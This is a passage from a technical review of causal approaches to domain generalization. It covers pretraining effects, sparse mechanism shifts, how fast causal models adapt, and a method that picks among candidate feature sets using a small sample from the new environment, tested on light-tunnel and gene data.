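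This can explain only part of the benchmark results. Adding effects of the outcome helped in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt identified any, but they identified none in the other 11, including the food stamps task. A proper test of the explanation would need a task in which the outcome's mechanism is known to have changed, such as one with records from before and after a new treatment. That test should show whether the effects of the outcome account for the full-feature predictor's advantage.

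Whether a difference between states counts as a changed mechanism or a missing cause also depends on which variables are recorded. A state's eligibility rule is part of the mechanism unless the table includes it, in which case it is a parent of the outcome. Including the rule could make one mechanism valid in every state, but a model would still need training data with enough different rules to learn their effect.

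### Broad data and pretraining

Ordinary training already gives less weight to features that vary across the training environments, as in the example where each hospital's reagent adds its own constant. The more varied the training data, the less an invariance penalty can add. With few environments, the penalty has little variation to use, and Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that it can even do harm, because it may discard information about the stable causes. A predictor that is best in every environment must be best in the training environments, and its representation must keep all of that information.

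Pretraining extends the range of the data much further. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% on the PACS images for ordinary pooled training of one linear layer on top of a large CLIP model, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed. Adding information about the environment did not change that model's average, but it raised the average of a small model from another family from 87.6% to 89.0%.

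In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tested how far such results depend on what a model learned in pretraining. They used a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Before training it further, they measured how closely it matched each test image with a caption naming the correct label. They then split the images in five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched groups and compared methods on each group.

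| Training after pretraining | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL, which aligns features across environments | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the new environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Staying close to the pretrained model helped, but aligning the environments did not. Poorly matched images are harder in general, since even models trained on the new environment were less accurate on them. But CLIPood trailed those models by only 6 points on well-matched images and by 19 points on poorly matched ones, which suggests that its robustness comes largely from pretraining. ERM did worse than no further training, so this result supports broad data more than it supports ERM.

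Further training can also make a model lose useful features it learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* warns that this may happen when a pretrained model's representation is forced to be invariant. Ordinary training (ERM) carries a similar risk. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) started from a medical-imaging model whose features were already stable across environments, but retraining the whole model or only its final part with ERM did not produce a predictor that was robust to new environments.

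According to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data. For example, a pretrained model may recognise a cow in a sketch even if it was fine-tuned only on photographs. But if all the cows in those photographs stood on grass, the model can still learn to rely on the grass.

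*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) varied the number of training rows from 10,000 to about ten million in eight tasks, including predicting delivery times, flight delays and bank fraud. Most of the test data came from later periods than the training data. More rows usually improved predictions on this later data, both for boosted trees and for neural networks. Beyond about a million rows, however, the effect depended on which data the researchers used to choose each model's settings. When they used data resembling the training set, additional rows made neural networks better on such data but worse on the later data in several tasks. Boosted trees mostly gained less or got slightly worse. Choosing the settings on data from a later period generally prevented the decline.

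Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and take the training rows as input, showed a related problem. Recent versions gained more consistently from extra rows than earlier ones. Adding rows from the later period improved their predictions, but under strong shifts performance still fell as the rest of the training set grew. These results show that more rows can't replace more varied environments, since a larger sample from the same period also lets a model learn patterns that hold only in that period. Rubachev and colleagues did not test causal feature sets, so it remains unknown whether dropping non-causes would have helped.

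## What can be reused when some data from the new environment are available?

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can often record outcomes for some of its own patients. So far, modularity has been a reason to look for a predictor that needs no changes. With these data, it is also a reason to relearn only the mechanisms that differ between the hospitals and keep the rest. If only a few differ, this should take fewer patients than training a new model.

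Take the hospital with the noisier assay. An analyst who knows the causal graph, and knows that only the amount of noise in the assay differs, needs one new number, the variance v of that noise. The analyst can estimate it from the differences between marker and severity in 20 local patients. The best predictor of severity is then

(vX₁ + X₂)/(v + 1)

With the true value, v = 4, its risk is 0.80, compared with 1 for the load alone and 1.25 for the old full-feature predictor. A rough estimate of v is enough, because any value between 2 and 8 keeps the risk below 0.9. With 20 patients the risk averages about 0.82, whereas re-estimating both regression coefficients from the same patients gives about 0.89.

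Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) observe in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* that an analyst who knows the graph can estimate each factor of the causal factorisation in a different environment, provided that environment records the variable and all its parents. For example, the analyst could estimate the link between load and severity at one hospital and the link between severity and marker at another, even if nobody had measured load and marker in the same patient.

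### Counting what has to change

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) compares how much a model must relearn with a causal factorisation and with a backward one. Suppose an analyst sorts loads and severities into N levels each. In the causal model, the distribution of load has N − 1 free parameters, because its probabilities must sum to 1, and the distribution of severity has N − 1 at each of the N loads. The total is N² − 1, the same as for a model that factorises backwards, from severity to load.

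If the new patients have different loads but load still produces severity in the same way, the causal model has to relearn only the N − 1 parameters for the distribution of load. The backward model has to relearn all N² − 1, because the change alters both how common each severity is and which loads go with it. For N = 10, the counts are 9 and 99. If the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of parameters, the backward model needs 11 times as many. But if the mechanism for severity changes instead, the causal model has to relearn 90 parameters and the backward model 99, so the causal model has little advantage.

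The learner doesn't have to know which mechanism changed. When it trains on data from the new environment, each example shifts the model's parameters to make that example more probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that these shifts average to zero for the parameters of any factor that has the right parents, was correct before the change and describes a mechanism that stayed the same.

In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10 and a changed distribution of the cause, both models eventually performed equally well, but the causal model needed fewer examples to get there. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples.

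Bengio and colleagues then used the speed of adaptation to infer which variable is the cause. Let p be the current belief that A causes B. Each model predicts the new examples one at a time and learns from each in turn, and L is the probability it gives to the whole sequence. The method adjusts p to reduce

−log[p L(A→B) + (1 − p) L(B→A)]

Each adjustment moves p towards the value that Bayes' rule gives. For example, if p is 0.5 and the A→B model made the sequence four times as probable as the other model did, p moves towards 0.8. Many short sequences are more informative than one long one, because the two models eventually become equally good.

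### When the causal model is slower

Having fewer parameters to relearn doesn't guarantee faster learning. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, 2020) point out that error bounds for this kind of training typically depend on how far the parameters must move, not on how many there are. When the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model has fewer parameters to relearn and also a shorter distance to move them. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance is at least N times as large for the backward model as for the causal one.

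The result can reverse when an intervention sets the effect without regard to the cause. Write s for the logarithms of a distribution's probabilities, shifted to average zero, and s* for the same quantity in the effect's new distribution. With X as the cause and Y as the effect, the squared distances are

causal: Σₓ ‖s(Y|x) − s*‖²

backward: ‖s(Y) − s*‖² + Σᵧ ‖s(X|y) − s(X)‖²

The causal model stores a separate distribution of the effect for each of the N values of the cause, so it has to move all N to s*. The backward model has to move only one distribution to s*, and how far its other distributions must move doesn't depend on s*. If s* is far enough from the old distributions, the backward model has less total distance to cover. An analyst who inferred the causal direction from adaptation speed would then choose the wrong one.

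Simulations with N = 20 confirmed this. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the mechanisms uniformly from all possible distributions, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the backward model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was still faster over an equal mix of the two kinds of change. When they drew the mechanisms differently, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. Results were similar for normally distributed variables.

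Later comparisons also found smaller or less consistent advantages than expected from the parameter count. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models with separate modules, although their updates were concentrated in the modules whose mechanisms had changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) considers a sensitive attribute alongside the cause and effect, and finds that the causal and anticausal models adapt equally fast when only that attribute's distribution changes, because both represent it the same way. Faster adaptation is therefore good evidence of causal direction only if there is reason to think that the change was in the cause's distribution.

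### Finding the graph from sparse shifts

An analyst can count how many of a model's factors change instead of timing how fast the model adapts. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that if exactly one of two mechanisms changes, both factors of the backward factorisation change, barring coincidences. The causal direction is then the one in which only one factor changes.

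For larger graphs, the Mechanism Shift Score counts the factors that differ between each pair of environments and adds up the counts. No candidate graph scores lower than the true one. The table applies the score to the original hospital, the one with more variable loads and the one with the noisier assay. Data from one hospital cannot distinguish the three graphs.

| Graph | Original and variable loads | Original and noisier assay | Variable loads and noisier assay | Score |
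|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y → X₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| X₁ ← Y → X₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| X₁ ← Y ← X₂ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The true graph has the lowest score. Comparing environments in pairs matters because, across many environments, every mechanism may have changed somewhere even if any two environments differ in only a few mechanisms.

Perry and colleagues also bound how many environments are enough. If each mechanism differs between two environments with probability ρ, and M graphs fit the data from a single environment, then E environments single out the true graph with probability at least

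1 − M(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊E/2⌋

For three graphs and a probability of 95%, this requires 30 environments at ρ = 0.5 and 88 at ρ = 0.1 or 0.9. Very rare shifts provide little information, and so do shifts that affect almost everything. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, as the three hospitals show.

On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, the method found a single best graph, and most of its arrows agreed with the network that biologists accept. The method assumes that no hidden common causes vary within an environment. Perry and colleagues stress that sparsity is a hypothesis that is hard to check. If every mechanism differs slightly between every pair of environments, all graphs get the same score. They note that the method may still work if only a few of the differences are large enough for a statistical test to detect. In that case, more data could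 make the results worse.

A later result does not require sparsity. In *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that one can identify the whole graph from a base environment and two others, with any number of variables and even with nonlinear mechanisms. The equations must stay the same in all three environments while the distribution of every noise term changes. The equations must also be invertible, so that the observed variables determine the noise, and there must be no hidden common causes. Montagna and Locatello tested the method only on synthetic data. For the hospitals, the patients, the consistency of care and the assay's noise would all have to differ.

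Relearning a mechanism also requires knowing which one changed. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) shows that identifying the changed mechanisms can be easier than finding the causal graph. When the recorded data are linear mixtures of hidden factors, its method identifies which factors' mechanisms shifted, using fewer environments than there are factors. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that has moved to a new setting. The agent counts each stored mechanism's wrong predictions, retests the mechanisms whose counts exceed a threshold, and changes only the ones it selects.

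### Choosing among candidates with a few outcomes

Kostin and colleagues study what an analyst gains from incomplete causal knowledge. Their method trains linear predictors rather than relearning individual mechanisms. It fits one predictor on each of many candidate feature sets, using plentiful data from the old environments (the source data), and then chooses among them using a small labelled sample from the new environment (the target sample).

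Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidate feature sets. In the four-feature example, an analyst who knows the graph and the shift set needs to consider only {X₁, X₂, X₄} and the full set, which is always on the list. If the source environments differ only in X₁, invariance tests narrow the list to the eight sets that contain X₁. An analyst with no causal knowledge has to consider all 16 sets.

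The method splits the target sample in half and proceeds in two steps:

1. Fit an ordinary regression with all the features to one half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this regression's by more than sampling error could explain. If no candidate is left, return the regression.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with small errors. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from the average, then recompute it. Repeat until no more candidates drop out, and return the average. If a round would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the average.

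The first step protects against cases where using the source data makes predictions worse. If the new hospital has a treatment that lowers everyone's severity, all the source-trained predictors may be wrong, and with a large enough target sample they will be rejected. The second step uses an average because picking the candidate with the smallest observed error has a weaker guarantee. With M candidates and n target cases, the extra risk from picking is at most of order √(log M / n), while the extra risk from averaging can be as low as order log M / n. For 512 candidates and 100 target cases, these rates are about 0.25 and 0.06, ignoring constants.

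The main theorem bounds the excess risk, which is how far a predictor's risk in the new environment exceeds that of the best linear predictor there. With probability at least 1 − α, the method's excess risk is at most

min{ C(d + log(1/α))/n , ε* + Δ_max + 3r }

The left-hand term is the usual bound for a regression with d features trained on the target sample alone. In the right-hand term, ε* is the excess risk of the best candidate and r is the error from limited source data, which disappears as those data grow. Δ_max is the largest gap in risk between the best candidate and any candidate the method cannot reliably reject. The method is therefore never much worse than training on the target sample alone, and it can be much better if one candidate is good and the others are clearly worse.

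The theorem assumes bounded variables, features that are not redundant, and a minimum target sample of order d log d. Beyond that minimum, the sample size needed doesn't depend on how accurate the best candidate is. An ordinary regression needs about d/ε cases to reach an excess risk of ε, or 2,000 cases for 20 features and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants.

With two candidates and enough source data, about 1/Δ target cases are sufficient to do as well as the better candidate, where Δ is the difference between their risks in the new environment. This holds if the better candidate's excess risk is small compared with Δ or 1/n, where n is the number of target cases. To see where 1/Δ comes from, suppose one candidate is exactly right and the other is always too high by √Δ. If the noise has variance 1, the average error over n cases has a standard error of 1/√n, so the bias of √Δ can be distinguished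 from the noise only when n is larger than about 1/Δ.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method works with substantially fewer cases. If n is below a constant times 1/Δ, any method that picks one of the two candidates has, in some environments, at least a fixed chance of picking the worse one. A method that may combine the candidates or ignore them still has a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least Δ/8. This is true even with unlimited source data. But the missed improvement is limited, because Δ is then smaller than a constant divided by n.

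### Why large shifts make the choice easier

In the four-feature example, the risks of the predictor from {X₁, X₂, X₄} and the full-feature predictor differ by |t²/9 − 1/6|.

| Shift t | Better predictor | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four features | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | all four features | 0.06 | 18 |
| 2 | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1.61 | 0.6 |

The last column shows only how the required sample size changes with t, since the theorem doesn't specify the constants and the minimum sample size still applies. Near t = 1.22, no realistic sample can distinguish the two predictors, but the choice between them hardly matters there.

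Kostin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for linear models in which the shift adds something to the variables. The risk of an invariant set stays the same, and the risk of any other set grows in proportion to t², barring exact coincidences. About log M / t² target cases, subject to the minimum, are therefore enough to do at least as well as the worst invariant set on the list. But a larger shift doesn't help to choose between invariant sets, because their risks don't change. For example, the risks of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} differ by 1/2 at every t.

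Simulations of this example showed the same behaviour with only four or eight target cases. The method followed the full-feature predictor when the shift was small and {X₁, X₂, X₄} when it was large. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to reject the unstable candidates, and the method did worse than {X₁, X₂, X₄} alone. This problem was worse with longer lists of candidates and smaller with eight cases instead of four.

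Relearning the changed mechanism can do better than any choice between feature sets. If the analyst knows that only a constant has changed in the equation for X₃, the average of X₃ − Y over n target cases estimates that constant. Subtracting this estimate from X₃ gives the full-feature predictor a risk of 1/3 + 1/(9n), or 0.36 with four cases, however large the shift. The best invariant set has a risk of at least 0.5. However, relearning requires a stronger assumption about how the mechanism changed.

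With a large enough target sample, ordinary regression also approaches 1/3 without any causal knowledge. Similarly, the intensive-care hospitals with the most patients did best using only their own data.

Causal knowledge also rules out fewer candidate feature sets than one might expect if the list must include the best set for every possible shift. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which all features but one are causes of the outcome, and only the remaining feature's mechanism can change. With ten features, the list must still contain at least 513 of the 1,024 possible sets, because different changes to that mechanism can happen to favour different sets, including some that are not invariant.

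### A light tunnel and ten genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the method on the light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, predicting one light sensor's reading from eight other variables. The source data came from three environments with 10,000 measurements each, and the target environment had a different intervention that caused a strong shift. The candidate feature sets were those that passed invariant causal prediction's test across the source environments.

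The predictor trained on the pooled source data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then by the predictor that used only the features shared by all the accepted sets. The new method had a low error with few target cases. With more cases, it also did better than picking the candidate with the smallest observed error. The comparison supports keeping the whole list of invariant sets instead of only their intersection. It doesn't show how often this would help outside the laboratory, where a strong shift in a known system is rare.

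A second test involved predicting the brightness of the tunnel's lamps from photographs. The 21 candidates were linear predictors built on a pretrained CLIP model and fitted by ordinary training, IRM or a third method on various combinations of source environments. The three predictors trained on all the source environments were very similar and had large errors. The new method did about as well as the best candidate or a predictor trained on the target sample, whichever was better. Picking the candidate with the smallest observed error sometimes did worse than using the target sample alone.

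For both tests, Kostin and colleagues set the method's rejection thresholds from the estimated noise in the target sample. They say this worked best in practice, but it may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Causal knowledge was harder to use with the gene data. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes in a set of human cells and predicted the activity of one from the other nine. They trained on undisturbed cells and three environments, each with one gene suppressed, and chose the environment with the largest shift as the target. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, even when they tested smaller groups of environments. They attribute this to the many unrecorded genes that affect the recorded ones, and possibly to nonlinear relationships.

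They therefore used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, with target samples of 5 to 60 cells and a test set of 62. This list reflects no causal knowledge. The theorem holds for any list of predictors, so it still applies, but any advantage over training on the target sample alone would come from reusing the source data, not from knowing which genes are causes.
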